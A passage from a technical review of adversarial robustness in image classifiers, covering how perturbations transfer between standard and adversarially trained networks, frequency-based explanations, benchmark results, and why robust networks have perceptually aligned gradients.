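Tsipras and colleagues proved that it does for a standard type of linear classifier if η is at least 4/√d, where d is the number of weak features. With η = 0.1, this requires at least 1,600 weak features instead of 900. Ordinary training then gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives the 95% classifier. They also proved that every classifier in this model faces a trade-off, so one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

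Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly, although real images don't come with labelled strong and weak features. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while the robust one gave them none. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard classifier on only the better-correlated pixels, it became robust without any adversarial training.

### Threshold filters in a digit classifier

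In one small network, the mechanism is visible in the weights. Mądry and colleagues trained a robust MNIST classifier with an L-infinity radius of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. It has 98.8% clean accuracy and keeps 89.3% under their strongest white-box attack. The first layer has 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. In a standard network all 32 are active. The robust network uses only three, and each of those has a single non-zero weight, so it handles every pixel separately:

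$$h(x) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

The filter outputs zero for any pixel value x below β/α, which is 0.5 if, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.5. An attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3. The filter returns zero for both values, so the change never reaches the second layer. An attacker can also lower a white pixel in the digit from 1 to 0.7, which reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but still leaves it distinct from the background.

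Most of an MNIST image is background. A perturbation made on a standard network can change much of it, but the thresholds erase those changes whatever their pattern. In the formula, the target's gradient is exactly zero at these pixels, so changing them adds nothing to the loss even when the source's gradient there is large.

Mądry and colleagues found the same kind of filters in two robust networks with different random starting weights, so the filters were not an accident of one training run. But thresholding alone doesn't make a network robust. When the group built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The later layers also have to stop relying on whatever fragile patterns remain. Thresholding suits MNIST in particular because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Much of a photograph's content is in intermediate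 pixel values, which thresholding would destroy.

### The frequency account

For photographs, a popular explanation is that standard networks rely on fine detail that robust networks ignore. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness or colour and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. If perturbations made on standard networks consisted mainly of high frequencies, and robust networks responded mainly to low ones, the perturbations would have little effect on robust networks.

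*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence for parts of the explanation. Standard ImageNet classifiers can reach over 50% accuracy on images filtered to keep only high frequencies, in which a person can see almost nothing. High frequencies therefore help to predict the label. Yin and colleagues also added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the errors. The standard network was sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest ones.

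PGD perturbations made on the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like natural images. Those made on the standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they had a higher proportion of high frequencies than natural images do.

Later work also found this change in sensitivity. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes findings that after adversarial training, it takes a much larger high-frequency change to alter a network's prediction, but the network is more vulnerable to low-frequency changes.

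The claim that adversarial perturbations are a high-frequency phenomenon is less well supported. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reviews contradictory results, with some studies finding networks most vulnerable at high frequencies and others building successful attacks from low ones. It cites *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya et al., 2021) for the view that the frequencies depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that they depend on both the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10, perturbations still did serious damage after a filter removed either their high or their low frequencies.

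According to Yin and colleagues, removing high frequencies is a poor defence because a standard network has weaknesses at nearly every frequency. An attacker who can no longer use the high ones will find others. This is why compressing images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, doesn't stop a determined attacker.

Another of their experiments shows that frequency content doesn't determine how a network responds. They trained a network on images with random noise that contained the same frequencies as fog, in the same amounts but arranged differently. The network became more resistant to low-frequency noise but worse at recognising images in fog. In the heaviest fog its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network.

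The arrangement probably matters for transfer as well. In a 32-by-32 image, the 9-by-9 block of lowest frequencies contains 81 of the 1,024 components. A perturbation spread evenly over all of them has about 8% of its energy, or 28% of its L2 size, in that block. A robust network that responded only to that block would therefore still be affected by more than a quarter of the perturbation's original size. A white-box attack at a quarter of the training radius lowered the accuracy of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin-B by 4.7 points, while full-size perturbations from a standard network lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network by only 1.3 points. The comparison is rough, since the networks, datasets and norms differ, but it suggests that even the low-frequency part of a standard network's perturbation mostly points in directions that don't harm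 a robust one.

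## Do stronger transfer attacks from standard models beat today's robust models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from plain PGD or a single gradient step. Researchers have since developed many attacks designed to make perturbations less specific to their source model, and Wang, Ge and colleagues collect more than a hundred of them. Many papers report that these attacks succeed against "adversarially trained" networks. Most of the apparent conflict with the weak transfer described above comes from which networks they attacked, how large the perturbations were and how they counted success.

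### Targets trained against a single step

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier evaluations relied mainly on standard targets and weak defences such as single-step adversarial training. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found a similar gap in the experiments behind ten explanations of transfer. Five explanations relied on tests with undefended targets, three on tests with single-step training, and only two on tests with PGD training.

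Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why single-step training gives so little protection. It rewards a low loss at one point per image, the point x_single that the attack reaches. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. It can also achieve it by making the attack miss:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{single}}, y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

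A single full-length step works only if the gradient at the clean image points towards higher loss at the end of the step. If the loss curves sharply close to the image, the step can end where the loss is low, even though other points within the budget have a high loss. The training loss is then as low as it would be for a robust network, so training does not favour real robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues found this in an ImageNet network, an Inception v3 trained with single-step perturbations of up to 16/256, practically the same as 16/255. These are its error rates at that budget, next to those of a standard Inception v3:

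| Attack | Standard network | Single-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| White-box, one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| White-box, random step and then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| White-box, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step, transferred from a standard Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The trained network seems almost immune to the one-step white-box attack, but a small random move before the gradient step raises its error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The transferred attack also does more damage than the one-step white-box attack, which suggests that the network's own gradient is a poor guide to its weaknesses. A shrunken gradient doesn't explain this, because its average length is 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the standard network.

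The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of its training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, it picks either the current network or one of the fixed networks to generate single-step adversarial examples, which replace half of the images. The network being trained can't weaken the perturbations that come from the fixed networks.

Ensemble adversarial training helped against the transfer attacks of the time. An Inception ResNet v2 trained with it misclassified 20.2% of clean images and 27.0% under the worst of 20 transfer attacks. With ordinary single-step adversarial training, the same architecture's error rates were 19.8% and 34.5%. But ensemble adversarial training did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks with several steps or a random start.

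Tramèr and colleagues also proved a limited guarantee for unseen transfer attacks, which holds only if these attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Later researchers tried to build stronger attacks, such as translation-invariant attacks, which smooth the source model's gradient. Djilani and colleagues report that these attacks, combined with random resizing of the image, originally had a success rate of about 60% against defended networks.

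A 2017 contest for defences against transfer attacks had already shown how uneven the protection was. The ensemble-trained network came first among 70 entries in the first round. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the final entries built on it. The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks. The eventual winner averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

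### Large budgets and errors that were already there

Transfer studies commonly use a budget of 16/255, four times the usual training radius of robust ImageNet networks. Adversarial training limits the loss only within the training radius, so success at 16/255 is weak evidence of whether the defence works inside it.

Counting the errors a target makes even without an attack, as Wang, Ge and colleagues do, can make it look weaker still. They computed perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 at 16/255. The table compares a plain iterative attack with GRA, one of the strongest gradient-based attacks they tested:

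| Target | Plain iterative attack | GRA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 36.5% | 84.6% | 48.1 |
| Standard Swin | 15.7% | 70.9% | 55.2 |
| HGD, a network that cleans images before classification | 5.9% | 73.6% | 67.7 |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 49.7% | 10.0 |

The adversarially trained network looks like the easiest of the four to fool under the plain attack, probably because it already misclassified many of these images without any attack. The increase from the plain attack to the stronger one is more informative, because clean errors contribute equally to both figures. That increase is by far the smallest for the adversarially trained network, while the cleaning defence loses nearly all its apparent advantage under the stronger attack.

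### Modern robust targets at 4/255

*RobustBlack* avoids both problems. Djilani and colleagues followed RobustBench's protocol, with 5,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and counted an attack as successful only when it changed the target's prediction. In the first experiment, they attacked two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained, so that architecture could not explain any difference between them. In the second, they attacked nine robust networks from RobustBench, from a small ResNet-18 to a Swin-L with almost 200 million weights.

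Every source in these two experiments was a standard network. For most attacks it was a single wide ResNet-50. Three of the strongest methods work as follows:

- **LGV**, mentioned earlier for retraining its source, saves copies of the weights along the way and computes the perturbation on this collection.
- **BASES** computes a perturbation on ten source networks together, checks how the target responds and adjusts how much each source counts in the next attempt.
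- **TREMBA** trains a generator on the source networks to turn a short list of numbers into a perturbation, then uses the target's answers to search for numbers that fool it.

BASES and TREMBA also query the target, so only LGV is a pure transfer attack. The table gives success rates at 4/255:

| Attack | Queries the target? | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
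| PGD with momentum (MI) | No | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Random resizing (DI) | No | 71.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Gradient smoothing (TI) | No | 43.6% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| LGV | No | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Yes | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Yes | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

No pure transfer attack had a success rate above 3% on any of the nine robust networks. The improvements that raised success rates from 58% to 90% on a standard target raised them by about one percentage point on a robust one. One set of results in *RobustBlack* lists 1.3% instead of 2.9% for LGV on the robust ResNet-50, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

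With full access to the target, AutoAttack still succeeded on 43.8% of images against the robust ResNet-50 and 26.0% against the Swin-L. Dividing LGV's success rates by these figures gives normalised transfer rates of about 7% for the ResNet-50 and 4% for the Swin-L.

Square, an attack that uses no source model, did much better. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that lower the target's confidence in the correct label. With up to 1,000 queries per image, it fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 16.1% of images and the Swin-L on 8.7%, about a third of AutoAttack's success rate on each model.

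Square and BASES both query the target, but BASES can only search combinations of perturbations from standard networks, while Square can try patterns that no standard network would produce. BASES did no better against the robust ResNet-50 than LGV, which never queries the target. The comparison suggests that the main limitation is the perturbation directions available from the source, as the gradient account predicts, though Square and BASES also differ in how many queries they make.

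Improving the target network's training protected it from transfer attacks more than making it larger did. Among three networks with ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack's success fell from 50.5% on the ResNet-18 to 42.9% on the wide ResNet-50. LGV's success did not fall with size. It was 2.3% on the ResNet-18, 2.9% on the ResNet-50 and 2.6% on the wide ResNet-50. On all four networks whose training also used extensive pretraining and data augmentation, LGV's success was about 1%, whatever their size. The main exception to the trend is a classifier that mixes a robust network with a standard one, which was easier to fool than its place in the white-box ranking suggests.

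### Averages that hide the robust targets

A separate benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), also found very weak transfer between standard and robust networks. It tested every pairing of standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. With the random-resizing attack, the best source against the robust ResNet-50 was the robust ConvNeXt-B. The standard ResNet-50 did worse despite having the same architecture as the target, so training mattered more than architecture in this comparison.

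That result is easy to miss in the benchmark's main ranking, which averages each attack's success over 17 ImageNet targets, only three of them adversarially trained. An attack that fooled the 14 standard networks on every image and the three robust ones on none would score 82%. The best combination of attacks that Zheng and colleagues tried scored 78.5%, so even a score that high doesn't necessarily mean an attack works on robust networks.

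### Larger budgets and longer attacks

Success rises with the budget, but slowly for pure transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues repeated their experiments at two larger budgets, again with standard sources:

| Attack | Robust ResNet-50: 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Robust Swin-L: 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 2.9% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Gradient smoothing (TI) | 2.8% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
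| BASES | 2.8% | 5.1% | 13.8% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| TREMBA | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 16.4% |

At 16/255, LGV fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images. Against the robust ResNet-50, LGV still failed on about 85% of images, although the perturbations were four times that model's training radius. TREMBA's success rate rose most with the larger budget, reaching 32.7%. But TREMBA uses queries to fit its perturbation to the target, so this result doesn't show that perturbations transfer well at 16/255.

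Running the attacks for five times as many iterations at 16/255 made little difference. No transfer attack gained as much as three percentage points against the robust ResNet-50, and a few did worse against the Swin-L. Part of the reason applies to attacks on any model. Zheng and colleagues found that most transfer attacks stop improving after about 50 iterations, while those that rely on momentum do best at ten and then get worse. They attribute the decline to accumulated old gradients, which push later steps in the wrong direction.

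Djilani and colleagues also gave the two query-assisted attacks more computation. At 4/255, quadrupling the computation raised TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 from 3.6% to 5.2%, while BASES stayed below 3%. At 16/255, doubling the number of queries raised TREMBA's success rate from 32.7% to 37.8% and that of BASES from 13.8% to 14.1%.

### Perturbations designed for robust targets

Since robust networks respond more to broad patterns than to fine detail, some attacks try to produce broader patterns. Gradient smoothing is the simplest way. Before each step, the attacker replaces the gradient at every pixel with a weighted average over its neighbourhood:

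$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta_S, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

W is a grid of weights that are largest in the middle, θ_S are the source model's parameters, and the asterisk means the grid slides over the whole image, taking a weighted average at each position. Djilani and colleagues used a 15-by-15 grid. Averaging mostly cancels rapid changes from pixel to pixel, so neighbouring pixels tend to move in the same direction and the perturbation becomes mostly low-frequency.

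The tested version of this attack also includes random resizing, so comparing it with DI roughly isolates the effect of smoothing. On the standard ResNet-50, smoothing lowered success from 71.3% to 43.6%. On the robust ResNet-50, it raised success from 2.2% to 2.8% at 4/255 and from 13.1% to 18.0% at 16/255. On the Swin-L, it raised success from 4.5% to 6.8% at 16/255.

Smoothing therefore helps, as expected, and at 16/255 it made TI the strongest pure transfer attack on the robust ResNet-50. But success within the training radius remained tiny, which fits the earlier estimate that the low-frequency part of such perturbations does little harm to a robust network. Smoothing changes the spatial scale of the perturbation, but the standard network still determines the direction in which it pushes the image.

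Other attacks are designed to make visibly meaningful changes, which should affect any network that recognises objects roughly as people do. Two attacks in *BlackboxBench*, FIA and NAA, weaken the internal features that matter most for the correct label and strengthen unimportant ones. Two others, DRA and IAA, push the image away from what is typical of its class. In one example, IAA gradually covered a photograph of a dam with bubble-like shapes until the network labelled it "bubble".

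Zheng and colleagues found that all four of these attacks were very strong at large budgets but weakened more than other attacks at small ones. At 0.01, or about 2.5/255, they failed on the dam photograph, while LGV changed its label to "groyne", a similar structure. At 0.04, or about 10/255, the four attacks drew the network's attention away from the dam. RobustBench's budget of 4/255 is much closer to the smaller of these, so it leaves little room for a recognisable change. The benchmark's averages mix standard and robust targets, so they don't show whether meaningful perturbations have a particular advantage against robust targets.

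Researchers have begun to use harder tests for attacks. *Frame the adversary* (2026) evaluates an attack that builds structured perturbations on networks that include RobustBench models, and limits the comparison attacks to 4/255 on ImageNet. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines when random resizing helps or hurts a transfer attack, and offers a gradient test that takes little compute to tell the two cases apart. It warns that a badly chosen attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

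Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing only with undefended source models can also understate the accuracy lost to a transfer attack, by a factor of up to 3.73. For most attacks in *RobustBlack*, replacing the standard source with a robust one increased success against robust targets far more than smoothing did.

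## Why do strongly robust networks produce perturbations that people can recognise?

A large perturbation computed on a standard network looks like noise. One computed on a strongly robust network changes visible parts of objects, for example by adding stripes, and the result can pass for a picture of another class. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on standard and robust networks with the same large perturbation budget. When they blended an original photograph with the version altered on a robust network, the intermediate images also looked plausible.

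The difference is visible in the input gradient at the unaltered image. Displayed as a picture, the gradient looks like noise in a standard network but follows edges in an adversarially trained one. Researchers call gradients of the second kind perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by randomized smoothing rather than adversarial training. Randomized smoothing averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image.

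### Pictures made with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images. They fitted a normal distribution to the training images of a class and drew a starting image from it, which looked like little more than blurred patches of colour. They then changed this image with 60 steps of targeted PGD towards the class, allowing a perturbation of up to 40, on a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 radius of 3. This produced recognisable pictures of the class, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

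The robust classifier's pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on one common measure of image quality and much worse on another. The Inception Score rises when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0 and BigGAN's scored 233.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On this measure, the robust classifier's pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which can transfer to the network that computes the score. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures look real.

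Later work uses robust classifiers to steer dedicated image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images with a robust classifier than with a standard one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its guiding classifier adversarially for this reason.

### Why small patterns lose their influence

Adversarial training sets a threshold that a feature must pass to be useful. Tsipras and colleagues derive it for a linear classifier that returns the sign of w · x, where the label y is +1 or −1. The margin y(w · x) is positive when the answer is correct, and an L-infinity attack of size ε lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. On average, this leaves

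$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,(w\cdot x)\,]-\varepsilon\|w\|_1=\sum_i |w_i|\,\big(s_i\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]-\varepsilon\big)$$

where s_i is the sign of the weight w_i. A feature adds to the margin only if its average agreement with the label is greater than ε. In the earlier example, the weak features fail this test and the strong one passes.

A deep network combines pixels into patterns, but a similar threshold applies. Only patterns that differ between classes by more than the radius keep their influence. An attacker who follows the robust network's gradient can raise the loss only through these patterns, and has to change them a lot to alter the label.

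This explains why the perturbations have large-scale structure, but not fully why people recognise it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people also ignore small pixel changes, so training against such changes makes the network more like human vision. But that argument applies only to small changes. A network could be unaffected by them and still depend on large patterns that mean nothing to a person.

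### Training radius and attack budget

The striking pictures come from budgets far beyond the training radius. Tsipras and colleagues chose them so that the changes would be visible:

| Images | Norm | Training radius | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 | 32/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
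| Restricted ImageNet | L-infinity | 1.3/255 | 64/255 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Restricted ImageNet contains the animal photographs from ImageNet that fit into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. MNIST is the exception in the table because its L-infinity training radius is almost a third of the distance from black to white.

For a 224-by-224 colour image, the L-infinity budget of 4/255 used in RobustBench-style tests allows an L2 change of at most 6.1, less than a sixth of the 40 in the table. The 16/255 budget typical of transfer studies allows up to 24.3, so perturbations from a robust source can contain much more visible structure in those studies.

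Santurkar and colleagues used an L2 budget of 300 to turn photographs into other classes, on a network trained with a budget of 3.5. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, so a budget of 300 is large enough to replace one photograph with another. The demonstration therefore doesn't show what a small perturbation looks like. It is still informative about the network, because the same procedure on a standard network generally gives only a grainy version of the original.

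A very small training radius leaves fine patterns that PGD can still use, as in the earlier example, but a very large one also suppresses differences needed to tell classes apart.

### Alignment with the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a direct mathematical link between robustness and gradients that resemble the image. For a linear classifier with weights z and no constant term, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label of image x has length

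$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the gradient of the classifier's score, so for images of a given length, robustness and resemblance are the same quantity. Take an image with two pixels, valued 3 and 4. If the weights are also 3 and 4, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 5. If they are 4 and −2, a length of 0.89 is enough.

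Etmann and colleagues then trained neural networks with different penalties on the size of the gradient, without adversarial training. On ImageNet, the networks with higher median robustness also had gradients more closely aligned with the images. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off. For individual images within one network, robustness and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. They attribute the lack of correlation on ImageNet to those networks being far from linear.

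Their measure compares the gradient with the original image, so it does less to explain why an attack aimed at "zebra" in a thousand-class network adds stripes to a horse.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that also covers new objects. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and they model this part as a thin curved surface, the data manifold. Small steps along the surface turn one plausible image into another, while steps off it add patterns that natural images don't contain. A gradient that lies along the surface should therefore look like a plausible change to a picture.

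They proved that this happens exactly when the network is relatively insensitive to changes off the surface. Let f be one of the network's outputs, g its gradient and u a small amount of random noise. Since f changes by about g · u, averaging over the noise gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

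where the subscript marks the part that points off the surface. If both sides equal 0.1, off-manifold noise accounts for a tenth of the output's average squared change, and a tenth of the gradient's squared length points off the surface.

The theorem relates two descriptions of the same gradient, so the explanation still depends on why robust training would make the network less sensitive to off-manifold changes in particular. Penalties for sensitivity apply equally in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell classes apart, but can ignore changes off the manifold without doing worse on the training data. They did not prove that training a deep network works this way.

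Their experiments support the argument. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods at increasing strengths, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it. Stronger training at first reduced sensitivity to changes off the surface, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

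Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make a noisy image more typical of its class. Similarity increased with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Under the linear account, alignment always improves with robustness, so the decline favours the manifold account. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because Etmann and colleagues measured the gradients' resemblance to the input image rather than to a diffusion model's gradient.

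The manifold account also needs to separate the object from its background, since a change of background can look natural too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore propose that aligned gradients follow only the part of the image that helps to predict the label. To test this, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much wider in a robust network.

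Even robust networks seem to accept many inputs unlike any photograph as examples of a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. This result is compatible with recognisable gradients, which concern only small steps from natural images.

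### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment. They trained networks only on clean images and added a reward for gradients that point in a chosen reference direction. One set of references pointed from the current image to another image, such as a fixed example of each class or the average of its training images. Another came from a diffusion model. The reward depended only on the gradient's direction, not its length. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

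| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one fixed image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

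Alignment alone therefore produced substantial robustness, and a stronger reward increased both alignment and robustness. Under L2 attacks, the best version's accuracy came within six points of L2 adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was eight points lower. The gap to L-infinity adversarial training at 8/255 was much larger.

It is less clear that the gradients helped because people could recognise them. The direction towards one fixed photograph is a crude guide to what a class looks like, yet it accounted for most of the gain under L2 attacks. That direction is the fixed photograph minus the current image, so rewarding gradients for following it also rewards them for resembling the current image, as in the linear theory. The gradients may also have changed size, even though the reward ignores length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that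 size and direction tend to change together. Etmann and colleagues warned of the same difficulty with their own alignment penalty.

### Experiments with people

The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that early claims about human perception relied mostly on researchers looking at pictures. Gaziv and colleagues tested such claims on 119 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories. The perturbations came from four ResNet-50s: a standard one and three trained with L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

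Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. When perturbations with a budget of 30 came from the network trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Random changes of the same size don't normally disturb human recognition.

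As a control, Gaziv and colleagues moved each photograph towards a real photograph of the desired category, within the same budget. This had no effect on people's choices, probably because a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. The robust network's perturbations were a much more efficient way to suggest the new category. They also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the desired category 55% of the time.

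The training radius affected the results roughly as the manifold account predicts. A radius of 1 gave much weaker effects than 3, while a radius of 10 required larger budgets than 3 for the same disruption. Three networks are too few to show which radius is best. People needed perturbations about twice as large to be disrupted as often as a second robust network with the same design and training.

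Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied which changes to an image barely affect a network's response. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image. The resulting image is called a model metamer. If the network were insensitive only to changes that also make little difference to people, people would recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

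Groups of about 20 people sorted these images into 16 categories. Their accuracy was close to chance for the late layers of standard networks, where many of the images looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise, but training on random perturbations of equal size did not. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth helped less than adversarial training, so removing fine detail does not fully explain the improvement. People still did not fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any adversarially trained network.

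The two results are consistent because the experiments test different things. Gaziv and colleagues changed natural images in the ways that a robust network responds to most. Feather and colleagues started from noise, and anything the network didn't respond to could stay in the picture. Adversarial training directly teaches a network to ignore small changes, but doesn't require it to respond to every large change that a person would notice.

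More robustness doesn't reliably make a network more human-like, either. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the networks' metamers (ρ = 0.31, P = 0.099). They also found that one modified version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, had much more recognisable metamers than another that was about equally robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also argues that robustness doesn't imply human-like categorisation.

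Other recent work finds the effect in new tasks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used networks that predict activity in the human brain. Perturbations meant to change the predicted response of a face-selective area made images look more or less like faces only when they came from robust networks, not standard ones. The robust networks needed considerably larger perturbations, and the study suggests using the images in later experiments on people. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

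### Recognisable changes at small budgets

Papers often call these perturbations "semantic", a judgement about appearance that studies make in different ways. Ganz and colleagues looked at images produced by large targeted attacks. Srinivas and colleagues used an automatic similarity score, computed with a standard network, that tends to agree with human judgements. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to choose among nine categories, so their results don't show that the altered images looked like convincing photographs.

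A perturbation can also reflect a real pattern in the data without depicting the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained an L-infinity-robust classifier to separate horses from zebras, and it appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Changing a zebra image until this network classified it as a horse did not produce a plausible horse. Robust training had stopped the network from relying on patterns that were easy to reverse, but a large blue background is hard to reverse and still predicts the label.

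A perturbation computed on a strongly robust network at 4/255 may contain the beginnings of another animal's face, too faint for a viewer to notice. The strongest effects on people came at an L2 budget of 30, about five times the largest L2 change that 4/255 allows. An L-infinity attack can make the pattern even harder to see, because it changes pixels with weak gradients as much as the rest. A person's failure to see the pattern doesn't show whether a standard network responds to it.

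## Do perturbations from strongly robust networks fool standard networks?

Perturbations of size 4/255 made on a strongly robust network fool standard networks on only a small share of images. At 16/255, they can fool most standard networks most of the time. Networks adversarially trained with a very small radius are often better sources than standard networks. The published results look contradictory largely because the studies used different perturbation sizes and training radii.

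### The worked example in reverse

In the earlier example, the standard classifier averaged 900 weak features, while the robust classifier used only the one strong feature. Perturbations made on the standard classifier did not fool the robust one.

Attacks also fail to transfer from the robust classifier to the standard one, with the same budget of 0.2 per feature. The robust classifier's gradient is zero for every weak feature, so the attack changes only the strong feature, for example from 1 to 0.8. The standard classifier gives the strong feature no weight, so its accuracy stays at 99.87%.

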